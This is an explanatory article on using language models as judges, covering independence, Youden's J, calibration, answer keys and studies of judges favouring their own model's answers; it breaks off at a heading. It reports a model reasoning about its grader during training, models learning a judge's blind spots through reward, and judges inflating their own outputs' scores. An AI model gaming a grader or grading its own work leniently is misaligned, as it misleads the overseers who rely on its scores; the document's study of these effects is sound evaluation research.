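# Using a language model as a judge: its independence from the system it judges, and how far its confidence scores can be trusted

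## How a language model is used as a judge, and what independence means

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model (LLM), the judge, grade the output of another, the judged model. A verdict is the judge's decision on one item, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice of the better of two answers. A model's pass rate is the share of its answers that the judge marks as correct.

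Language model judges fill a gap between human grading and automatic metrics, two older methods that *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares. People can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, are fast and repeatable, but they need a task with a fixed target. A language model can follow written instructions to grade thousands of open-ended texts quickly.

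*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. People can prefer a wrong answer, so this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. G-Eval, another method from 2023, gave the judge written criteria.

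### Four formats

Suppose a shop cuts the price of a 40-euro coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 10%, and two models calculate the final price. One correctly answers 33 euros and shows its steps. The other answers 34 euros because it subtracts 10 from 25 and applies a 15% discount.

In single-answer grading, the judge receives the question and one answer and returns a score. It might give the 34-euro answer 6 out of 10 because the working is clear but contains a mistake. This method takes only one call per answer. Zheng and colleagues warned that these scores may not reflect small differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

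In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Here it should pick the 33-euro answer. The judge needs no absolute scale, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it returned the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the other two judges they tried were less consistent. To correct for this, they ran each comparison twice and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Scores and comparisons also can't always be converted into each other. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer that scored 5 can lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4, and that a judge can prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to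 Z.

A rubric breaks the grade into yes-or-no criteria. For the coat, these could be "gives the price after the cut as 30 euros", "applies the 10% to the reduced price" and "ends at 33 euros". The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the share met, sometimes weighted. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some are negative criteria, which lower an answer's score when met.

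A judge has the least left to decide when it has an answer key, meaning a reference answer or an automatic test that settles whether an answer is correct. Given the key "33 euros", the judge only has to recognise that "€33.00" matches and "34" does not. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answers in front of it. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still misgrade answers to it. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence of error rates today.

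### What judges do in 2026

Developers now use a judge's verdicts to compare models, test their safety, filter machine-written training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to repeat what scored well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes several of these uses. In each of the following cases, the judge and the model it judges come from the same developer.

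Anthropic's broadest safety test is an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model places the model being tested in simulated situations, drawn from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Each model goes through about 4,100 sessions. A judge model then scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as cooperation with misuse or false claims to have finished a task. For Mythos 5.1, the judge was its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the investigators. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios are chosen. It concludes that Mythos 5.1 behaves slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, the judge. This ranking is sound only if the judge is equally strict with all three models.

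The capability results also use Claude judges. Claude Opus 4.8 checked solutions to 71 research-level physics problems against known answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, against rubrics written by experts. The published DRACO scores came from a different judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer available. The DRACO paper found that changing the judge can move absolute scores by 10 to 25 points while the order of the systems stays the same. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing its DRACO scores with the published ones.

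Anthropic has since released version 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in that model's system card, a judge again scores transcripts from 1 to 10, this time for signs that the model internally treats a situation as a test.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and one accuracy figure hides which kind it makes. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

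J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whether it tosses a coin (0.5 + 0.5 − 1) or passes everything (1 + 0 − 1). If 90% of the answers are correct, the judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time but still has a J of 0.

Suppose model B answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The judge passes 540 (90%) of the correct answers and fails 80% of the 400 wrong ones, so 80 wrong answers also pass. B's pass rate is 620 out of 1,000, or 62%, and the judge's J is 0.70. The pass rate is close to the true 60% partly by luck, because the 60 correct answers that the judge failed nearly offset the 80 wrong ones it passed.

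The general relation is:

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true share correct

J is therefore the fraction of a real change in accuracy that appears in the pass rate. If B improved from 60% to 70% correct and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the pass rate would rise from 62% to 69%, seven points instead of ten. Correcting a reported score means solving this equation for the true accuracy, using estimates of the judge's two error rates.

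### Independence

A judge is independent of the models it grades if, once we know whether an answer is correct, the verdict does not depend on who wrote it. In symbols, for any judged model M:

P(pass | correct, written by M) = P(pass | correct)

P(pass | wrong, written by M) = P(pass | wrong)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, independence means that the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity for every model it judges. An independent judge need not be accurate. If two models face the same error rates, the gap between their measured pass rates is J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) times the true gap. A mediocre independent judge therefore understates the differences between models but still ranks them correctly, given enough questions and a J above zero.

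Suppose model A also gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right and is related to the judge. The judge passes 90% of A's correct answers, as it does with B's, but fails only 65% of A's wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Correct answers that pass | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 140 | 80 |
| Pass rate | 68% | 62% |
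| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A leads by six points over a model that is exactly as good. Asking more questions will not remove this lead, because that reduces only random error. A standard significance test that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples puts the lead at nearly three standard errors, so it would count as statistically significant.

The judge treats A and B differently only when their answers are wrong, so checking only its verdicts on correct answers would miss the difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore bases its measure on the false-positive rate for each judged model, which is how often the judge marks a criterion as met when the model objectively failed it. This rate equals 1 minus specificity, so it is 35% for A and 20% for B. The paper then compares the judge's rate on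 its own outputs with its rate on those of unrelated models, so that a judge that is lenient with every model does not count as biased.

The rates can differ even if the judge does not favour A, because A's wrong answers may be closer to correct than B's and harder for any judge to catch. The definition still counts this as a failure of independence, and it should, because the reported lead is false either way. But the remedy depends on the cause, so a careful tester has to allow for this difficulty before attributing the unequal rates to the judge's relationship with A.

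The definition also assumes that there is a way to establish which answers are correct, but there is none for a criterion like "the tone is reassuring". In their study of HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues instead used a majority vote among five judges from different developers as the reference. They note that this makes a judge's bias look smaller than it is, because the vote includes models from the same families as the judges being tested.

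### Three ways independence fails

The judge may have the wrong information, and often it has too little. A judge that cannot work out whether the coat costs 33 or 34 euros can only go by the answer's length, tone and layout, which differ from one model to the next. Zheng et al. took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. Two of their three judges each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A judge with this weakness favours whichever model writes longer answers, even if it is unrelated to that model. You et al. describe a problem that better reasoning cannot fix. When the judged model acts through tools, its transcript may look complete even though the files are not in the state they should be, and a judge that receives only the transcript cannot detect this.

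Telling a judge which model wrote a transcript can also bias its grades. Anthropic had its models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling them either that Claude had written the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told that Claude was the author, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. Because the transcripts were identical in both conditions, the test measures only the effect of the label, not any bias towards Claude's actual style.

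A judge may also lack independence because it is related to the model it judges. Relatedness is usually defined by model family, meaning models from one developer that share a lineage. A judge may rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants, which is called self-preference. It may also make the same mistakes as a related model. If both models learned from similar training data to add successive discounts together, A will write 34 euros and the judge will accept it, even if A's name is removed from the answer. A judge from another company may still be related to A. Pombal and colleagues observe that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or through distillation (training one model on another's output), and that there is no settled way to measure this.

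Finally, the judged model may have learned from the judge. When a judge's scores serve as rewards, training reinforces the answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones. The model's remaining errors are then disproportionately ones this judge misses, so the judge's specificity drops for this model but not for others. This can happen even if the two models were unrelated before training. Training on text produced by the judge or a related model can have a similar effect, known as preference leakage.

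Anthropic's training records show that, at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding episodes, although the prompts had not mentioned one. In training tasks related to alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic does not think that most of these cases involved gaming the grader, and some of the graders were fixed tests, not language models. The records are evidence that a model in training can consider how it will be scored, but they do not establish that Mythos 5.1 learned any particular judge's blind spots.

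### Calibration

A judge can also report how sure it is, for instance "fail, 80% confident". Its confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. The way a language model produces these scores doesn't guarantee calibration, so they can't be read as probabilities until someone has compared them with the outcomes.

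Calibration also depends on whose answers the judge is grading. In the example, the judge correctly judges 800 of A's 1,000 answers (passing 540 correct ones and failing 260 wrong ones) and 860 of B's 1,000, which is 83% overall. If it reported 83% confidence in every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but three points overconfident on A's answers and three points underconfident on B's. The gap between A and B is wider among the answers the judge passes, where 79% of A's are correct and 87% of B's.

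## Deciding what the judge is shown

The tester decides what to show the judge besides the question and the answer. The main options are an answer key, the source document behind the answer, the judged model's reasoning, the author's name and the verdicts of other judges. A correct key or the right source can make a judge far more accurate. Including the author's name or another judge's verdict mostly adds information that can sway the judge regardless of what the answer says.

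### An answer key

A judge without an answer key has to work out the correct answer itself. The simplest method is to solve the question and pass every answer that matches its own solution. The judge then makes no mistakes when its solution is right, but when its solution is wrong, it fails every correct answer and passes any wrong answer that repeats its mistake. For example, if a coat costs 33 euros and the judge calculates 34, it fails answers of 33 and passes answers of 34. On such questions, its sensitivity is 0. If a fraction c of the wrong answers repeat its mistake, its specificity is 1 − c and Youden's J is −c, which is worse than the 0 expected from a coin toss. Real judges usually do somewhat better because they also read the working and sometimes notice their own mistake.

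*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) measured how much worse judges do on questions they can't answer. The questions came from the maths and reasoning sections of MT-Bench, with corrected answer keys, and from BFF-Bench, a new set of 160 business and finance questions with keys written by human experts. People labelled 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Five judges then graded with no key, with a key the judge had written itself, and with the human key. The table gives their agreement with the human labels in pairwise comparisons, as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

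| Judge | Could answer: no key | Own key | Human key | Couldn't answer: no key | Own key | Human key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

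A human-written answer key helps the judge on all questions, and most on those it couldn't answer, whereas one the judge writes itself helps only where it already knows the answer. A human key can also make up for a weaker model. When grading single answers, the small Qwen judge reached a kappa of 0.63 with human keys, against 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. A judge that can answer most of a benchmark will have high overall agreement even if it grades the hardest questions badly, and those are often the questions that separate strong models.

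The human graders used the same keys and were told to treat them as correct, so some of the gain from showing a judge the human key comes from the judge and the graders sharing a key. Any remaining faulty key would also make a good judge look unable to answer the question, and its correct verdicts would be counted as errors. The experts checked the BFF-Bench keys repeatedly, and I would not expect these effects to explain differences as large as those in the table.

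The correctness of the answer key matters more than who wrote it. GPT-4 wrote the original MT-Bench keys, and 15 of the 40 for maths and reasoning were faulty. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong keys, average agreement was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no key. The judges marked many correct answers wrong because those answers differed from the key, so sensitivity dropped while specificity stayed high. A key for an unrelated question did not have this effect. Keys that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones, which suggests that a model can write the keys as long as people check them.

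A correct key also helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the keys in four question-answering datasets and asked thirteen judges to grade against the replacements. Half of the answers matched the new key, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would score 50%. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the key. The drop nearly vanished when the new key agreed with the judge's own answer. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The risk is greatest when the key is newer than the judge's training data. Swapping a few dozen keys is an easy way to test whether a particular judge follows them.

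### The source document

Many answers have no answer key but are based on a source, such as the article being summarized or the passages a search assistant retrieved. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judges the same outputs with and without the source. They used seven public datasets, which cover answers from retrieved passages, translation, news summaries, instruction following, question answering and dialogue, claim checking, and arithmetic.

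In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages did not contain the answer. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs. When it was shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

The clearest measurement comes from 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) had a J of 0.13 to 0.17 without the document and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. The worst judge with the document was far better than the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

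For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues also tried showing the judge a human-written reference summary. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 632 sentences for factual errors. Here, a correct sentence passes if the judge does not flag it. J is calculated from the published balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), so it can differ by 0.01 from the value calculated from the rounded columns.

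| Shown with the summary | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Reference summary | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Article | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Article and reference summary | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.24 |

Seeing the article stopped the judge from flagging correct sentences but did not help it find more errors. Adding the reference summary undid most of that gain. A reference is only one of many good summaries, and the judge apparently treated true sentences as errors when the reference left them out. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped more than the source. J was 0.29 with neither, 0.70 with the source and 0.84 with the reference answer.

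*RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine writing, found that a high-quality reference was the most useful part of the judge's prompt, even for open-ended texts. The judge in that study had to predict which of two texts people would rate higher, which differs from checking each sentence for errors. A reference that shows what good writing looks like may still be poor evidence about facts.

A judge can find most of the same errors from a small part of the source. For answers written from retrieved passages, a judge shown only the three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) still caught 98% of the errors it caught with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms. Placing the source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered detection by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing it with the wrong document was much worse. False alarms rose from 7.5 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared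 with 12.4 when the judge saw no source. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms with almost no loss in detection.

These retrieval figures depend partly on the method used to match a judge's complaints to the errors people had marked. With a lenient method, showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. With a strict method based on quoted text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The results on claims avoid this problem because each claim has a single label. The source also helped little with long documents, and it reduced detection in two tests of translation out of English.

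Missing material can do more damage when a model revises its work on the judge's advice. In the instruction-following test, the model's initial responses satisfied 84% of the requirements. That fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that saw only the response, but rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback. Hiding only the formatting and content requirements from the judge, as if they were in a system prompt, still lowered the pass rate by 8 points. A judge therefore needs to see the system prompt as well as the user's request.

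### The judged model's reasoning

If only the final answer counts and there is a reliable key, showing the reasoning behind the answer adds little except a chance to persuade the judge. The judge does need to see the reasoning if the method counts. The human graders in *No Free Labels*, for example, marked an answer wrong when its result matched the key but its steps did not.

If the judge has no answer key, showing it the system's working gives it steps to check, but consistent working can still be wrong. When Kumar and colleagues took a judge that lacked the source and added a detector for contradictions within an answer, the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%, because the answers contradicted their sources rather than themselves. An argument from a model that has more information than the judge raises the same difficulty, since it too can be consistent and wrong.

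A judge evaluating an agent needs the record of the agent's actions, but that record may not be enough. You et al. describe judges that reread files, query databases or rerun code before they decide. These checks take more computation and make the judge more complicated. In their comparison on preference benchmarks, these judges produced uneven gains, although such benchmarks do not directly test how well a judge gathers evidence.

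### Names and other judges' verdicts

The author's name carries no information about whether a particular answer is correct, so the tester should remove it, even though Anthropic's test of labels found that they had only a small effect.

Other judges' verdicts could alert a judge to an error it had missed, but they can also sway it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested a similar situation. A model answered a question, read the opinions of six named people and answered again. Six judges then rated the same revised answer with and without seeing those opinions. Seeing them changed the ratings. It made the effect of the opinions look larger to some judges and smaller to others, so no single correction would work for all of them.

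Letting judges see each other's verdicts loses the main benefit of having several. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if two of them copy the first, it is right only 80% of the time. The tester should collect the verdicts separately before combining them, and should expect a smaller gain if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

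### Missing and leaked information

When the judge lacks the information it needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, J falls towards 0. Whether specificity or sensitivity falls more depends on whether the judge tends to accept or reject answers it can't check. The judge that accepted the cautious reply about the second floor passed a wrong answer, which lowers specificity. The judge of news summaries flagged most correct sentences, which lowers sensitivity. Guerra and colleagues also found lower sensitivity when judges lacked the key. Judges gave answers known to be correct a high rating 73.3% of the time without the key and 97.5% of the time with it.

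Information leaks when the judge's prompt presents the judged model's view of the answer, or a related model's, as evidence. This usually happens because a model from the same family wrote the answer key or rubric. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge matches answers to the key perfectly. A model related to A wrote the key, which is wrong on 100 questions. On those questions, A repeats the key's mistake 60 times and gives the true answer 20 times, while B repeats the mistake 10 times and gives the true answer 50 times. The judge therefore marks 640 of A's answers correct and 560 of B's, although the two models are equally accurate.

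| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers that pass | 580 of 600 | 550 of 600 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 60 of 400 | 10 of 400 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 92% |
| Specificity | 85% | 98% |
| Pass rate | 64% | 56% |

Model A scores eight points higher than an equally good model. J for the two models together is 0.85, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the leak. The tester can find it only by calculating sensitivity and specificity for each model separately. The labels for this test have to come from a different key, because the judge would look perfect when measured against the faulty one.

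A rubric can leak in a similar way. If its author drafted it from one of A's answers, it may require points that A tends to make, and B's correct answers will fail for omitting them. Krumdick and colleagues found direct evidence of a leak through keys. Judges passed their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, and the gap was wider when a judge used a key it had written than when it had no key. More evidence can help a judge that lacks information, but fixing a leak requires the tester to replace or independently check the material that carries it.

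### What to show for each format

| Format | Show the judge | Leave out | Check first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer without a key | Question, answer, relevant source passages, and any system prompt the answer had to follow | Author's name, other verdicts | Whether the judge can answer the questions itself |
| Pairwise comparison | The same material for both answers, in both orders, plus a verified key if only one answer is correct | Names, earlier scores, a reference summary as evidence about facts | Agreement with human labels on the questions the judge can't answer |
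| Rubric | Specific criteria and the source needed to check them | Criteria drafted from one judged model's answers | Who wrote the criteria, and whether correct answers can fail them |
| Answer key | Question, verified key and final answer, with the working only if the method counts | Unchecked keys from the judge or a judged model's family | A sample of the keys, and whether the judge follows a swapped key |
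| Any format, for an agent's work | Instructions, record of actions, test results and the final state of files or databases | The agent's own claim of success as the only evidence | Whether the record matches the actual state |

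## Testing whether a judge favours its own model's answers

If a judge often prefers its own model's answers to other models' answers, that is only weak evidence of self-preference, because the answers may really be better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Two of the models came from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. On a fairer measure than this win rate, both judges favour themselves. The win rate exaggerates Opus's bias and hides Qwen's, because the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers best and Qwen's worst.

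Questions with known answers make it possible to separate deserved wins from undeserved ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in maths, general knowledge and code. Looking only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, they calculated two rates:

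legitimate share = P(own answer correct | judge picks own answer)

harmful rate = P(judge picks own answer | own answer wrong, other answer right)

On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model was rarely the one in the wrong. Suppose it is right on 950 of 1,000 such questions and picks its own answer on 940 of those 950. If it also picks its own answer on 43 of the 50 questions it got wrong, its harmful rate is 86% (43 of 50), but its legitimate share is about 96% (940 of 983).

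A high harmful rate does not prove self-preference, because the question may be so hard that the judge would accept a wrong answer from any source. A sound test therefore needs a comparison, and the main studies chose different ones.

### Hold the answer fixed and change the judge

Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For an answer by model j, with J judges and r(k) as the rank that judge k gives it:

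rank bias = [sum of r(k) over all judges except j] / (J − 1) − r(j)

If the seven outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the judges rank the same text. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges, five of which are shown in the table, had a positive bias. Score bias is the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5, with the sign reversed so that a positive number still means favouritism.

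| Judge | Win rate of own answers | Rank bias | Score bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, yet ranked them near the top, which suggests that it scores all answers strictly. Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids this problem, but it limits how large the measured bias can be. The published win rates and mean ranks imply that the outside judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its bias could not have exceeded about 1.0, because no answer can rank higher than 1. Opus's bias of +0.97 was close to that limit, so its lower figure is not evidence that it is fairer than the GPT judges.

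The bias did not depend on telling judges which model wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues added that label to every answer on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. It was still 1.26 when they removed the scoring criteria on 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't establish that a judge favours the other model in its family.

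The outside judges can be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the only judge to detect a dosing error in competing models' answers, it would be right to rank its own answer higher, but the formula would still count this as bias. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they reported the results.

However, the eight judges can't all be right. If each ranked its own answer correctly, their ranks would be 1 to 8 in some order and would average 4.5. The win rates imply an average of about 3.4. So, assuming there is a correct order, the judges as a group overrated their own answers by about one position, however good or bad the outside judges are. The published figure of 1.22 is a little larger because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. Only an independent standard of correctness can show how much of the error belongs to each judge.

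### Count false passes against an automatic key

Pombal and colleagues used tasks that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with hidden tests. Their twelve judges had to say whether each output met an instruction or passed a test. The measure of self-preference is a ratio of false-positive rates:

ratio = (false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs) / (average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs)

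A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, they ranged from 0.83 to 20, and eight of the twelve were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, although 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were correct.

GPT-5's own code failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, but as a judge GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%. That is 20 times the average of 1.9% for unrelated models. GPT-5 judged the code of all twelve models, so those 128 errors are only 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts. Overall accuracy therefore barely reflects self-preference in a strong model, because the model produces few wrong answers for the judge to wrongly pass.

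The ratio also exaggerates the practical effect. The 128 false passes raise GPT-5's share of tests passed by 2.3 percentage points. An average unrelated model gains about 0.4 points from false passes, so GPT-5's undeserved advantage is about two points, which could still decide a close ranking.

Ratios can also understate how much a judge favours its own answers. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have gone above 1.04 however much it favoured itself. It helps to report both rates along with their ratio.

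A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison uses between 200 and 250 tests, and the uncertainty intervals are wide. Two programs can also fail the same test because of different mistakes, one subtle and one obvious, so some of the gap may still exist because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot.

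On HealthBench, where the reference is the vote of five judges, Pombal and colleagues measured the shift in a model's total score:

shift = (judge's score for the model − reference score for the model) − (average of that difference over all models)

Subtracting the average removes the judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6, while Llama 4 Maverick lowered its own by 0.2. Gemma 3 4B also lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points, so it understated the difference between the two models by 23 points. The choice of reference also affects the result. GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67 when Pombal and colleagues left a related model out of the vote.

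### Swap in another model's wrong answer

An answer key shows that the judge accepted a wrong answer but not why. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with this by changing the author. They first took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded how likely the judge was to prefer its own. They then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. Any extra preference for the judge's own answer counts as self-preference:

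excess = average of [P(judge prefers own worse answer) − P(judge prefers other model's worse answer)]

A paired t-test, which divides this average by its standard error, shows whether the excess is larger than chance would produce.

The swap makes a large difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers.

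Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way and reported a headline figure of 89.6%. According to their paper's introduction, the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, but the abstract applies the figure to the results that remain statistically significant. The published results support the introduction. The figure is the simple average of the percentage drops in the judge's rate across 50 combinations of judge and task, where a fall from 50% to an excess of 5 points, for example, is a drop of 90%. Including four omitted combinations on news summaries would raise the average to 93.5%.

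The average includes some drops of more than 100%, which occurred when judges preferred the other model's wrong answer to their own. Capping those drops at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. More importantly, 28 of the 54 combinations still showed a significant excess after the swap. Among these, the average drop was about 75%, which left about a quarter of the original rate. The other 26 combinations showed no detectable self-preference after the swap.

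"Uncertainty" is also an interpretation. The swap shows that the judge accepts other models' wrong answers nearly as often as its own, but it could be guessing or it could share their mistakes. In one check, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge's model, and the results were similar but less precise. Some samples were small even before this restriction, such as the 20 maths problems for Qwen2.5-72B.

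### Use human scores when there is no key

For qualities such as helpfulness, the best available standard may be a human score. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models on six qualities, with three trained raters for each answer. They then fitted a regression to the scores that the same nine models gave as judges. In simplified notation:

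judge's score = a + d + b × human score + g × own + f × family + q + error

Here, a is a constant, d is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and q adjusts for the quality being rated. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge's own model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The term g measures self-preference, the extra points the judge gives its own model's answer over another that people scored equally. With b = 0.8, g = 0.25 and the other terms at zero, the judge gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if its own model wrote it and 0.40 otherwise.

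GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly, mainly when rating their faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, but the human scores of strong models differed by only 0.02, which is about the size of the self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The regression has two main weaknesses. First, it assumes that judges and people share all other preferences. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do and its own model writes long answers, the regression will count this as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that adding a term for length barely changed their estimates, but they couldn't do the same for every feature of style. Second, the human scores are noisy. If they miss part of a real difference in quality, a judge whose scores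 reflect it will appear biased towards the better model, which may be its own. The raters' agreement was fairly low after correcting for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time.

### Proposed causes

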